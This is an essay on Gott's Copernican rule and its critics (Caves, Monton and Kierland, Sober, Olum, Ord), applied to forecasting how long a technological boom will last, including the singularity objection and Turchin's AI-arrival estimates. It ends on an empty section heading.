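# Gott's Copernican argument about how long a technological boom will last, and the singularity objection

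## Gott's rule and the question of a technological boom

People today are living through a period of unusually fast technological change, or a boom. The boom will presumably end, but nobody living through it can confidently predict when. A rule in probability would let them estimate how much longer it will last from its age alone. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published the rule in *Nature* in a paper titled *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects* (Gott, 1993). He meant it to apply to a wide range of things with a lifetime, including the human species.

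Gott's rule may not work for a boom. Gott first used it to guess how long the Berlin Wall would last, and historians rarely agree on when a boom began as they do on when the wall went up. Some people also expect technology to break with everything that came before. If they are right, the age of the present boom might be useless for predicting how long it will last.

### A tourist at the Berlin Wall

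In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) traced the idea to a summer holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West, so he asked what he could infer from the Wall's age alone. He was there because he happened to be in Europe, not because the Wall was going up or coming down. He reasoned that his visit therefore fell at a random point in the Wall's life, with a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that half, a quarter of the Wall's life is over, so its future is three times as long as its past. At the end, three quarters are over, so its future is a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that the Wall had an even chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later, in November 1989.

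Gott had visited the Wall about 29% of the way through its life. One correct forecast at even odds is weak evidence, roughly as good as calling one coin toss, but it was enough to make him write up the argument. Ferris (1999) later told the story in the *New Yorker* article *How to Predict Everything*.

Gott's rule rests on an assumption from astronomy. Edwin Hubble observed about the same number of galaxies receding from Earth in every direction. Cosmologists concluded that observers in every galaxy see the same thing, even though the pattern makes our galaxy look like the centre of an explosion. Gott defends this reasoning on the grounds that there are few special places and many ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one. He extended it to time with the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that one's moment of observation is not special within the life of the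 thing observed.

### The derivation

If something of age *t* and unknown total life *T* is observed at a random moment, the fraction of its life already over, *t*/*T*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. There is then a 95% chance that the fraction lies between 1/40 and 39/40, which leaves out 2.5% at each end. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, works through the two extremes. If 1/40 of the life is over, the future is 39 times as long as the past. If 39/40 is over, the future is 1/39 as long as the past. So with 95% probability the remaining life lies between *t*/39 and 39*t*.

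The future is at least *Y* times as long as the past exactly when the elapsed fraction of the total lifetime is no more than 1/(1+*Y*). Every value of that fraction is equally likely, so the probability of this is also 1/(1+*Y*). When *Y* is 1, the probability is a half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The probability is 3/4 when *Y* is 1/3 and 1/4 when *Y* is 3, so there is a 50% chance that the future will be between a third and three times as long as the past, which is the interval Gott used in Berlin.

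| Remaining life is at least | Probability | For the Wall in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 of the present age | 97.5% | about 2.5 months |
| 1/3 of the present age | 75% | 2 years 8 months |
| the present age | 50% | 8 years |
| 3 times the present age | 25% | 24 years |
| 9 times the present age | 10% | 72 years |
| 39 times the present age | 2.5% | 312 years |

The probabilities of longer remaining lives shrink so slowly that the average remaining life is infinite, whatever the current age, which is why the median is the figure to quote.

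The derivation moves from a claim about the age, given a fixed total life, to a claim about the total life, given a known age. The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, objected that probability theory does not allow this step without a prior, meaning the probabilities assigned to the possible total lengths before considering the present age. An example that Gott adapted from the philosopher John Leslie shows what a prior does. Someone draws a ball from one of two urns without knowing which. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, the other holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000, and the ball drawn is number 7. That draw is 100 times as likely from the small urn, so if the two urns were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 100 to 1 for the small one. If the large urn had instead been favoured 1,000 to 1 before the draw, it would still be favoured 10 to 1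 afterwards.

Gott's rule needs a scale-free prior, which puts as much weight on a lifetime of 1 to 10 years as on one of 10 to 100. Gott accepts this, and his defence is that he doesn't know the natural scale of durations, not that they lack one. That seems a fair description of a tourist at the Berlin Wall, but it fits less well with someone who has read some economic history and has views about how long booms usually last.

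Gott also set limits on the rule. He doesn't recommend it where statistics on comparable cases exist. Records of when other people died, for example, give a better estimate of a person's remaining years. He also notes that a wedding guest can't use the rule to forecast how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to witness its beginning. Someone who asks how long a boom will last because it has just begun and everybody is talking about it is more like the wedding guest than the tourist.

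### The human species and its radio signals

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old. By Gott's rule, there is a 95% probability that the species will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, for a total longevity of roughly 0.2 to 8 million years. Gott compares this with *Homo erectus*, which lasted 1.6 million years, and the Neanderthals, who lasted 300,000. Mammal species last 2 million years on average, and from that alone he calculates a 95% range of 50,000 to 7.4 million more years for a randomly chosen one. He finds the match sobering, but it is less striking than it looks because the upper limit on our species' remaining time is about 1,500 times the lower one, and an interval that wide would agree with many different estimates.

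The two calculations use different reference classes. A reference class is the pool from which one treats oneself, or one's case, as a random draw. The first calculation assumes that the present is a random moment in the whole life of humanity, and the second assumes that humanity is a random species among all mammals. The choice of class can change the answer, though here it makes little difference.

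The 1993 paper also discussed technological civilizations in the context of the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Grimaldi, Marcy and colleagues (2018), in *Area Coverage of Expanding E.T. Signals in the Galaxy*, cite it for an estimate that such a civilization emits detectable signals for 12,100 years, and mention a rival estimate from 1963 of a million years. They also take from Gott a rough upper limit of about one new transmitting civilization per century in the Galaxy. Multiplying Gott's two figures gives at most about 120 civilizations transmitting at any one time.

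Gott did not expect spectacular technology elsewhere either. The newsletter Science Frontiers quotes him as expecting no civilization in our Galaxy to have a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy output. He thought humans would not colonize the Galaxy, since living things seldom live up to their full potential.

None of this estimates how long a boom will last. A civilization can keep the ability to send radio signals for thousands of years after progress stops. It could also fall silent while its technology improves. Grimaldi and colleagues point out that optical fibre and precisely aimed lasers may already be limiting the leakage of radio waves from Earth. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who has defended Gott's reasoning, applied it to technology as a whole. In a passage quoted on the space-exploration site Centauri Dreams, he argues that technology hasn't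 existed for very long, so without other evidence we should expect it not to last very long in the future. He adds that people can do something about this, for instance by preventing pandemics. But by "technology" he means all technology since its first appearance, including centuries of slow progress.

### Human spaceflight

The closest case to a technological boom that Gott considered was human spaceflight. In 1993 people had been flying in space for 32 years, and he predicted with 95% confidence that they would continue for between 10 months and 1,248 years more. By the time of the 2007 paper, spaceflight was 45 years old, which gave it an even chance of lasting at least another 45. He repeated the argument at 48 years, in a piece quoted by Centauri Dreams (2012). The forecast lengthens as spaceflight continues. In 2026, at 65 years, the same arithmetic gives a range of 20 months to about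 2,500 years. Spaceflight passed the lower limit of the 1993 forecast within a year and reached its median in 2025, but the upper limit cannot be tested for more than a thousand years.

Gott argued that if spaceflight might stop within decades, people should use the time they have to plant a self-supporting colony on Mars. Expensive projects do get abandoned, and he cites as precedents the pyramid building of ancient Egypt and the Chinese voyages of exploration under Cheng Ho (Zheng He), which got as far as Africa.

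Gott explains that his 1,248 years counted all future years of human spaceflight, however many idle periods came between them. On that definition, a century with no launches need not be the end of human spaceflight, but a long enough idle period does end a boom. Spaceflight's own burst of rapid progress was over within about a dozen years of the first crewed flight, while the activity whose lifetime Gott estimated carried on. The Moon landings stopped in 1972, but people kept flying to orbit. In the same article, Gott complained that Wernher von Braun had planned to have astronauts on Mars by 1982 and that by 1989 President Bush was proposing 2019.

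A second complication in the Mars plan is that it makes a forecast in tons as well as years. NASA had lifted roughly 10,500 tons into low Earth orbit in 45 years. Gott suggested that the Copernican principle might give a 50% chance of lifting as much again in the next 45. That would be enough to land about 2,100 tons on Mars, where a colony of eight people would need only about 500. The quantity used to measure how long something lasts is its clock, and two clocks agree only while the activity runs at a steady rate.

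A technological boom hardly ever proceeds at a steady rate, so the forecast from Gott's rule depends on how the boom's age is measured. Suppose a boom is 50 years old and the amount of research done each year has doubled every decade. If its age is measured in years, the median forecast is that it will last another 50. If its age is measured by the research done, the median forecast is that it will produce as much research again as it has so far, which will take just under ten years at the same rate of growth. The rule gives no basis for choosing between these measures.

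### The singularity objection

A singularity here means a change after which technological progress is far faster than before. In some versions, nobody can foresee what follows. The most commonly proposed mechanism is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round speeds up the next. The objection to Gott's rule is that any forecast from a past duration treats the past and future as parts of one process. If the future breaks with the past, past durations give no basis for a forecast.

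Stated this simply, the objection leaves open whether the singularity would end the boom or be its most intense period. If it would end the boom, then a forecast of how much longer the boom will last is partly a forecast of when the singularity will arrive, and the objector has to explain why the boom's age is no evidence about when that will happen. If the boom would continue through the singularity, its age so far may well be a poor guide to how much longer it will last.

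Gott answered a similar objection in 1997. He wrote that some people might think space travel, genetic engineering and computers make our age special, because such discoveries could lead to new intelligent species, including machines, and so improve our chances of survival. Gott replied that living in a century of many discoveries is unsurprising, since populous centuries produce more discoveries and most people live in them. But it would be very surprising to live in the same century as a discovery that guaranteed our lineage a billion more years, because nearly all the observers in that lineage would live after it. Gott therefore argued that anyone who expects such a discovery should ask, "Why am I not an intelligent machine or genetically engineered?"

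Gott's argument counts only against a singularity followed by an enormous population of observers. It does not rule out one that leaves few observers or none. It also assumes that intelligent machines belong in the reference class, the set of observers Gott might have been. If they don't, the argument is much weaker.

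## When present age predicts remaining life

If people look at booms at random moments, 95% of those people will look during the middle 95% of a boom's life, however long booms last. Gott's derivation establishes only this arithmetical fact. A forecast also requires that a boom of one particular age, say 50 years, has a 95% chance of continuing for between 1/39 and 39 times that age. Whether it does depends on how long booms usually last.

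Suppose every boom lasts exactly 100 years. Someone who arrives at a random moment and uses Gott's 95% interval will be right 95% of the time, and wrong only if they arrive in the first two and a half years or the last two and a half. But in year 90, Gott's median forecast is another 90 years, and his rule gives a 90% chance of at least ten more, when exactly ten remain. In year 10, the median forecast is ten more years, when 90 remain. Averaged over the century, the median forecast is off by 50 years.

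In 2000, Caves gave the example of a captive who knows that poison gas will fill his cell 30 minutes after a timer starts. He wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. Gott's rule gives him a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes before the gas comes, but he knows he has exactly ten.

Toby Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023) shows that if we guess that things will last as long again as they already have, and we make the guess at random moments in their lives, half our guesses will be too high and half too low. This works for any distribution of lifetimes, including human ones. The guess is well calibrated in that sense, but Ord distinguishes calibration from accuracy, and the guess can still be very inaccurate. Nobody should expect an 80-year-old to live another 80 years, and that guess is no better because the same method guesses too low for children.

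Gott relied on the claim about random moments when Caves challenged him to bet on the survival of some elderly dogs. He replied that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample.

### Why the observer drops out

Suppose booms last either 10 years or 100, and both kinds start equally often, at random dates. A visitor who arrives at a random moment is ten times as likely to find a 100-year boom in progress as a 10-year one, because it lasts ten times as long. If the visitor then learns that the boom is in its fifth year, the two kinds become equally likely again, because every boom of either kind has exactly one fifth year. If the boom were in its 11th year, the visitor could rule out the 10-year kind, and ruling out booms that are too short is the only way that learning the age changes the original odds.

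This is the core of the analysis that Caves published in 2000 and Caves restated with diagrams in 2008. In symbols, let *w*(*T*) be the density of total lifetimes among all booms that ever start. The chance of catching a boom in progress is proportional to its length *T*. Given that it is in progress, its age is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *T*, so the density at any one age is 1/*T*. The two factors cancel:

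*T* × (1/*T*) × *w*(*T*) = *w*(*T*)

This leaves the ordinary distribution of lifetimes, excluding those shorter than the present age. If *S*(*T*) is the fraction of booms that last at least *T*, then a boom of age *t* lasts at least another *Yt* with probability *S*((1+*Y*)*t*)/*S*(*t*). An actuary would use the same formula, which has no term for when the observer happened to arrive.

Gott had endorsed a different calculation, which his critic P. Buch set out in *Nature*. It multiplies *w*(*T*) by 1/*T* but leaves out the factor of *T* that accounts for the greater chance of observing long-lived things. In the two-boom example, it would give odds of 10 to 1 that a boom in its fifth year is the short kind. Caves attributes the mistake to combining the factor 1/*T*, which is right for booms already known to be in progress, with *w*(*T*), which describes all booms that ever start.

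Gott's rule is true at every age only if the actuarial formula always equals 1/(1+*Y*). This requires *S*(*T*) to be proportional to 1/*T*, so that the density *w*(*T*) is proportional to 1/*T*². For every boom that lasts more than 100 years, there would have to be ten that last more than 10 years and a hundred that last more than one year, so booms would have no typical length.

This fits the scale-free prior described earlier, because that prior describes the booms in progress at a given moment. Among all booms that start, lifetimes of 1 to 10 years must be ten times as common as lifetimes of 10 to 100 years. But the longer booms last ten times as long on average, so the two groups are equally common among the booms in progress at any moment.

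Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best bet when we can't identify any time scale for the thing in question, but he objects that we usually can identify one.

### How much a time scale changes the forecast

A time scale makes the most difference when we know it exactly. Caves gives the example of an excited atom that has an average life of 20 minutes and has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour. The correct figure is 5%, whatever the atom's age, because the hazard (the chance per minute that it decays) never changes.

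Human institutions are less regular than atoms, and the example of the journal *Nature* shows how much the choice of assumption matters. In 1993, when *Nature* was 123 years old, Gott used the rule to forecast how long it would continue. Caves compared the rule with two alternatives. In one, an established journal has a constant hazard of 1 in 60 per year, where 60 years is roughly a human lifetime. In the other, the hazard falls as the journal ages, since past success may suggest future success, but the 60-year scale still has some effect.

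| *Nature* continues after 1993 for more than | Gott's rule | Falling hazard with a 60-year scale | Constant hazard of 1 in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 years | 50% | 30.5% | 12.9% |
| 492 years | 20% | 2.9% | 0.03% |
| 1,107 years | 10% | 0.2% | about 1 in 100 million |

Caves doesn't claim that either alternative is right. The 60 years is a rough guess, and the falling hazard is one of many he could have chosen. Still, any remotely plausible time scale removes most of the probability that Gott's rule puts on very long lives.

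Caves also applied Gott's rule to the Chicago Cubs, who in 2008 had not won a World Series since 1908. The rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without one. If each of the 30 clubs has an equal chance every year, the probability of a 99-year drought is 3.5%. Caves thought that players' careers and changes of ownership set a much shorter time scale than a century. The Cubs' win in 2016 doesn't settle which calculation was better, but few people who follow baseball would have bet at even odds on the drought lasting another 99 years.

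### The case for using age anyway

The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), defend a weaker version of Gott's idea. They imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers who doesn't know how long geysers last. Signs say that one geyser has been shooting for ten minutes and another for years. The visitor wouldn't be surprised to see the first one stop, but would be amazed to arrive just in time for the end of the second. Monton and Kierland conclude that a greater age often makes a longer future more likely, even if the odds aren't exactly Gott's.

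They think the best argument for the exact odds comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that only one prior leaves our predictions unchanged when we change the date of the observation or the unit of time. For example, if the visitor has misread the stopwatch and it shows ten years instead of ten minutes, then with Gott's prior the visitor should replace "minutes" with "years" in the forecast and keep all the numbers.

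Someone who hears that a boom is ten years old might accept a median forecast of ten more years. If they would hesitate to forecast another ten centuries after learning that the boom was actually ten centuries old, they have some time scale in mind, even if they can't say exactly what it is.

Monton and Kierland accept that we usually fail this test. They call Jaynes's proof beautiful but say it usually doesn't apply in practice, because we nearly always believe in some upper limit. The Sun's lifetime, for instance, limits how long anything on Earth can last.

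An upper limit on a boom's length can change the forecast long before the boom gets near it. If we keep Gott's prior for booms in progress but rule out any boom longer than 300 years, the median remaining life of a boom of age *t* is *t*(300 − *t*)/(300 + *t*). At age 10 this is just over 9 years, almost the same as Gott's forecast of 10 years. At age 50 it is 36 years. The median remaining life increases with age until the boom is about 124 years old, when it peaks at about 51 years, and then decreases, falling to 40 years by age 200.

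Monton and Kierland also reply to Caves's cancellation argument, mainly by arguing that Gott never said his prior described everything that ever starts. He could have meant the things that exist now, in which case the prior already includes the greater chance of observing long-lived things. They admit that rationality doesn't require either reading, so mathematics alone doesn't determine which population our ignorance prior should describe.

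The choice of prior makes a big difference, even though either one could express having no idea how long booms last. For the 50-year-old boom, with the same limit of 300 years, the median forecast is 36 more years if the prior is scale-free for booms in progress, and 72 if it is scale-free for all booms that start. Without the 300-year limit, the second prior gives no usable forecast, because the probabilities of longer and longer lives never add up to a finite total.

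Their other replies depend on what we know about the case. Caves assumes that start dates are spread evenly through time. If we knew that every geyser in the park was active now, the long-lived ones would have no advantage in being found, and the cancellation would fail. It would also fail if we were more likely to come across a geyser at some stages of its life than at others. These are fair points, but they don't justify a forecast from age alone, because anyone who relies on them has to know how booms are spread through history or at what stage people start asking about a boom.

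### People outside the boom

The cosmologist Ken Olum found the same cancellation in the doomsday argument, a related argument about human extinction. According to that argument, humanity will probably end sooner than we would otherwise think, because if it were going to last a very long time, we would be among the earliest people. About 60 billion people have been born so far, and Olum considers two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. A person picked at random is 1,000 times as likely to have our exact place in the birth order if the total is 200 billion, which seems to be strong evidence for the smaller number.

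Olum replies in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000) that we were also 1,000 times as likely to exist at all if the total is 200 trillion. The two factors cancel, so our earlier beliefs about the risk of disaster don't change.

Whether we should count the chance of existing is controversial. In Olum's example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The philosophers John Leslie and Nick Bostrom would put the probability of heads at 99%, while Olum puts it at 50%. He compares the situation to an experimenter who tosses the coin and then draws ten or a thousand subjects from a large pool. Being drawn at all is evidence for tails, and it exactly offsets the evidence for heads from the room number. Leslie and Bostrom's answer would be right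 if the experimenter had guaranteed you a place whichever way the coin fell.

Olum's position is easier to accept for a boom. Plenty of real people have lived in periods of slow progress, so we don't need to count people who might never have existed. Someone who finds herself in a boom, but could have been one of those people, is much like a subject drawn from the pool. Caves's cancellation is therefore more secure for booms than for the human species, because nobody was around to observe anything before the species began.

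Olum's argument also weakens Gott's answer to the singularity objection. If Olum is right, a huge future population of intelligent machines would raise the chance that we exist at all by the same factor that it lowers the chance that we come so early. The two effects would cancel, so the fact that we are not machines would be no evidence against such a future.

### Asking for data

While Caves and Olum object to how Gott uses his assumptions, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober objects to the assumptions themselves. In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), he argues that we make an empirical claim, which could be false, when we treat the present as a random moment in the life of the Berlin Wall or the Soviet Union.

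Sober also thinks that Gott's successes are a weak test. Checking that something ends within the 95% interval is like testing whether a coin is fair by checking that it gives between 1% and 99% heads in a hundred tosses. Most unfair coins would pass too. A better test would check the rule's more specific predictions. The Soviet Union was about 50 years old in 1969. If the rule holds for repressive regimes of that age, about one in forty should collapse within 1.3 years and one in forty should last more than 1,950 years longer. Sober bets that far fewer last that long. He doesn't count any regimes, so this is a guess, though a very plausible one.

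For species, Sober cites evidence the biologist Leigh Van Valen collected in 1973 that, within a given group of organisms, the chance of a genus or family going extinct doesn't depend on how long it has already existed. By Gott's rule, older ones should tend to have longer left. Sober concedes that genera and families are not species. He concludes that nobody can know in advance whether age is a good sign, a bad sign or no sign at all. Gott uses his rule when he has no data, but Sober expects most biologists to say that "you should go out and get some."

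Monton and Kierland find this advice unhelpful because Gott already agrees that data should override his rule, and sometimes no data are available. They also think Sober's position is hard to live by. If he drew no conclusions without data, he would be no more surprised to see an immensely old geyser stop in front of him than one that had just started. They admit that this agnosticism isn't irrational, but they don't share it.

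I think the two sides are answering different questions. Sober is right that the distribution of boom lengths is a fact about the world that can't be derived from a principle about observers, but someone may still need a forecast before the data are available, as Monton and Kierland point out.

### Lindy's law and unknown hazards

Van Valen's evidence is less of a problem for Gott than it looks. Ord points out that even when each group has its own constant hazard, greater age can still predict longer remaining life across all the groups together. Radioactive isotopes are the clearest case. An atom of a known isotope has the same expected remaining life at every age. But if we don't know which isotope an atom is, and it has lasted a year, it probably isn't one that decays in seconds. Its survival raises our estimate of its remaining life, even though its chance of decaying hasn't changed.

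This is one way to arrive at Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the expected remaining life of something grows in proportion to its age. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named it in 1982 after an anecdote about Lindy's Deli and the careers of comedians. Ord shows how it can come from simple ignorance about a hazard. Suppose a boom has a constant hazard, and we think every value from zero up to some maximum *K* is equally likely. Averaging over the possible hazards, the probability that it lasts at least *T* is

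*S*(*T*) = (1 − e^(−*KT*))/(*KT*)

Once *KT* is large, this is close to 1/(*KT*), which has the 1/*T* pattern Gott's rule needs. The derivation assumes nothing about when the observer arrived, so it is probably the best argument for using Gott's rule on a boom. The boom doesn't need to be getting stronger, because Ord finds that remaining life can grow with age even when the hazard rises as a power of age, as long as we are uncertain enough about the hazard's overall size.

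But the result depends on giving some probability to hazards very close to zero. If we are sure that a boom has a constant hazard of at least 2% a year, its median remaining life is at most about 35 years, however long it has already lasted. The effect also disappears if the hazard grows exponentially with age, as it does for people in later life.

More generally, Lindy's law corresponds to a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of things surviving to age *T* is proportional to *T*^(−*a*) for some positive number *a*. The larger *a* is, the rarer long lives are. Something that has reached age *t* survives to age *t* + *r* with probability (*t*/(*t* + *r*))^*a*. Setting this equal to a half gives the median remaining life, *r* = *t*(2^(1/*a*) − 1). The mean remaining life is *t*/(*a* − 1) if *a* is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

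| *a* | Median for a 50-year-old boom | Mean for a 50-year-old boom | Chance of lasting at least another 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 150 years | infinite | 71% |
| 1 (Gott's rule) | 50 years | infinite | 50% |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 100 years | 35% |
| 2 | 21 years | 50 years | 25% |
| 3 | 13 years | 25 years | 12.5% |

Ord explains that Gott's rule is incompatible with the common statement of Lindy's law, "expected remaining life equals age", though people often treat the two as the same. If "expected" refers to the mean, then *a* is 2, and a 50-year-old boom has only a one in four chance of lasting another 50 years. Under Gott's rule, *a* is 1 and the chance is one in two. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from alien technology, assumes that the mean remaining life is proportional to age. That requires *a* to be above 1, which narrowly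 excludes Gott's rule.

It isn't obvious which value of *a* suits a boom. Giving equal weight to every hazard down to zero makes *a* equal to 1. If we think very low hazards are rarer than that, *a* is higher and the forecasts are shorter. A random walk makes *a* equal to 1/2. Ord takes this case from the writer Nassim Taleb, who imagines that a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random until it falls below some minimum and the thing ends. The median remaining life is then three times the present age. All of these models predict that an older boom has longer to go, but their forecasts of how much longer differ by a factor of several.

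Age can also be informative when lifetimes have a characteristic scale. In *some misunderstanding of life expectancy with some good news* (2021), Taleb takes the average total life of things that have passed some age and divides it by that age. If the ratio tends to 1 as the age grows, lifetimes have a characteristic scale. If it stays above 1, they have none, and Lindy's law applies. Under the falling hazard that Caves tried for the journal *Nature*, the ratio tends to 1, but an older journal still has a longer expected remaining life, which grows more slowly than its age.

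### What counts as a time scale for a boom

The inference from a boom's age is only as strong as the case that the boom has no known time scale. Caves suggests that most human institutions have a time scale set by the 30 years of a generation or the length of a human life, because the people who run them and are loyal to them change at about that rate. A boom depends on firms, universities and governments, so the same scales may well apply to it. The lengths of earlier booms would be better evidence, if historians could agree on them, and physical limits to growth might provide a cut-off.

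How much it matters to know the time scale depends on the boom's age. Suppose the right model is a constant hazard of 1 in 60 per year, the figure Caves used for an established journal. The median remaining life is then 42 years at any age. Gott's rule gives a median of 10 years for a 10-year-old boom, 50 for a 50-year-old one and 200 for a 200-year-old one. For the 50-year-old boom the two medians are close, so knowing the time scale hardly changes the estimate. But Gott's rule gives that boom a 10% chance of lasting at least another 450 years, while the constant hazard gives it about 1 chance in 1,800.

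Even a good time scale may be less useful than current information about the boom itself. Caves thinks such information is usually a better guide to a thing's future than any prior, however carefully derived. For a play, that means ticket sales and the balance sheet. The equivalents for a boom would presumably include whether research is getting more expensive and whether investors are still willing to pay for it.

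## Dating a boom and measuring its length

A forecast from Gott's rule is proportional to the boom's age, so doubling the age doubles the median forecast and both ends of the 95% interval. To use the rule, a forecaster has to choose a start date, a definition of the boom's end and a way to measure elapsed time. Different reasonable choices can give medians from less than a decade to more than three centuries.

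### When the boom began

In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, the economist Naudé (2026) uses world output to date the start of the Industrial Revolution. Textbooks usually put it around 1760, with the mills, the steam engines and the spinning jenny. Naudé treats the GDP figures for the last two thousand years as a sample and looks for the level above which they follow a power law, the type of distribution behind Lindy's law. For each candidate level, he measures the largest gap between the data and the best-fitting power law, then chooses the level with the smallest gap. That level is $871 billion, the world's output in 1700. This makes industrial growth 326 years old, and Gott's rule then gives it a 95% chance of lasting between 8.4 and 12,714 more years.

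The 1700 start date is less precise than it looks. Between 1500 and 1700, Naudé tabulates output only once a century, so the method probably couldn't have produced a date such as 1660. He cites occupational records from England and Wales that put the main shift out of farming between 1600 and 1700, and he fits his own growth rate from 1750. He also mentions a claim that capitalism began on Madeira around 1450. Starting the boom then would raise the top of the interval to about 22,500 years.

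Naudé then says that civilizations stay technological for an average of about 6,500 years. He gets this number by halving the upper limit of the interval, but the interval is so lopsided that its midpoint is neither the mean nor the median of the distribution. Gott's rule gives a median of 326 years and an infinite mean. The chance of another 6,500 years is just under 5%.

The table compares Naudé's date with three others. In 1870, electric power and cheap steel were about to transform industry. In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, a release that could mark the start of the current AI boom. Both dates are illustrations, and other people would choose differently.

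| Start | Age in 2026 | 95% interval for remaining life | Median | Chance of lasting until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 326 years | 8.4 to 12,714 years | 326 years | 82% |
| 1760 | 266 years | 6.8 to 10,374 years | 266 years | 78% |
| 1870 | 156 years | 4 to 6,084 years | 156 years | 68% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 2 months to 273 years | 7 years | 9% |

Historians disagree over whether industrial growth started in 1700 or 1760, but the choice changes the last column by only a few percentage points. It matters far more whether the AI boom is the latest stretch of industrial growth or a separate boom with its own start date.

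Treating them as two booms and forecasting each from its own age causes trouble. *Against the Copernicans* (2007), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, shows why with an example of two plays, one of which opened before the other. Both have been running together for exactly as long as the newer play has been open, so Gott's rule gives the same odds that the newer play will still be running at any later date as that both will. These odds can be equal only if the newer play has no chance of outliving the older one, which is absurd for two unconnected plays.

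For booms that began in 1760 and 2019, the rule gives a 97% chance that the industrial boom is still going in 2033, a 50% chance that the AI boom is, and a 50% chance that both are. Under the rule, then, the AI boom has no chance of outliving the industrial one. This is more sensible than it was for the plays, since AI needs chips and chips need factories. But it also rules out an AI boom that replaces industrial growth with something much faster, using arithmetic that would apply equally to two plays.

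### What would count as the end

Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument* quotes Gott's definition of the end of the Berlin Wall, which covers two very different events. The Wall ends when somebody destroys it or when no visitors are left to observe it, whichever comes first.

A boom can also end in other ways. Progress may slow down. The economic historian Mokyr (2018) writes that growth was slow, intermittent and reversible for about 97% of recorded history, so a slowdown would be a return to normal. The economy may also collapse, as Naudé expects. He compares growth since 1700 to a tumour, doubling every 38 years until its host can't support it. A research boom may end because the researchers have built what they set out to build. Or a boom may give way to even faster growth. David Roodman, who studied long-run growth for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, concluded that any system whose growth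 rate rises with its size is inherently unstable. He thought the human future might be an explosion that eclipses the Industrial Revolution, or an implosion.

Gott's rule gives the odds that the boom will end by a certain date, but it doesn't distinguish between a research programme that succeeds and an economy that collapses. Naudé reads the interval of 8.4 to 12,714 years as the remaining life of industrial civilization, yet he expects economic growth to stop in far less than 400 years, partly because of a limit on waste heat. He dates the start of both industrial civilization and growth to 1700, so the rule gives them identical odds. But growth can hardly continue without industry, so if there is any chance that industry will continue after growth stops, growth must have the shorter life expectancy. Their shared age of 326 years isn't enough to work out how much shorter.

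If a kind of event would end a boom in the future, it must also count as an end when it happened in the past. AI research went through slumps in funding in the 1970s and the late 1980s, known as AI winters. If another AI winter would end the current boom, then the boom can't have begun in 1956, because the earlier winters would have ended it. Similarly, if a decade of weak growth is enough to end an industrial boom, the 1930s probably ended one. Counting smaller setbacks as ends makes the boom younger and the forecast shorter, which is reasonable because smaller setbacks usually happen sooner than larger ones.

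Whether a singularity would end the boom depends on what the forecaster wants to know. If the question is when technology will go back to changing slowly, a singularity would count as part of the boom, because progress would be further than ever from its pre-industrial pace. Someone planning a career or a pension would find it more useful to estimate how long the world will keep changing at roughly the present rate, and a singularity would end that period.

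Fast technological progress and the present rate of change can be given the same start date. If that date is 1760, then under Gott's rule, each has an even chance of lasting at least another 266 years. But the present rate can't outlast fast progress in general, and it will end first if a singularity comes before a slowdown. Gott's rule doesn't provide the probability of a singularity coming first, so the forecaster has to get it from another source.

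### Turchin's two dates for AI

In a 2015 post on the forum LessWrong, *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, Alexey Turchin applied Gott's rule twice to the arrival of strong AI, roughly meaning AI as capable as a person, and got dates 60 years apart. He took AI research to have begun in 1950. Measured in calendar years, the field was 65 years old in 2015, so he gave strong AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2080 and a 95% chance of arriving within about 1,300 years. He called this prediction rather vague and thought few people would disagree with it.

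He then measured the field's age by the amount of research. In his figures, the number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995, then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010. These rates suggested a doubling time of five to ten years, and he chose five because of the recent boom in neural networks. If the total doubles every five years, the next five years will produce as much research as all the years before them. The rule now gave a 50% chance of strong AI by 2020 and a 95% chance before 2035.

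The second forecast is sensitive to the doubling time. Growth of 50% every five years means a doubling about every eight and a half years, which moves the median to 2023 or 2024 and the 95% date to about 2052. Even with a doubling time of five years, the 95% date is closer to 2037 than 2035.

The year 2020 passed without strong AI, and AI research kept growing. This is only mild evidence against Turchin's second method, because his figures gave about a 22% chance that the growth would still be continuing in 2026. His calendar forecast has had no real test yet.

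Turchin himself pointed out several weaknesses. Complex projects tend to take more time and money than people expect. He was also counting research although he wasn't an AI researcher, and he doubted that he was observing the field at a random moment.

A commenter on the post found a more basic problem. The commenter argued that Turchin had estimated a 95% probability that the exponential growth of human AI research would have stopped by 2035. It could stop because the researchers had produced a strongly superhuman AI, but they might also discover that AI is impossible, move on to more exciting things or run out of resources. Another commenter added human extinction as a possible cause.

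The correction is right, and it also removes one of Turchin's assumptions. To convert an amount of research into a date, he had to assume that exponential growth would continue until AI arrived. If the boom is defined as the period of exponential growth, the growth continues until the boom ends, and the conversion to years is safe. Because the commenter specified "human" AI research, a singularity also counts as an end. If machines took over, human AI research would have stopped growing even if AI research as a whole grew faster than ever.

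### Why age drops out on a growing clock

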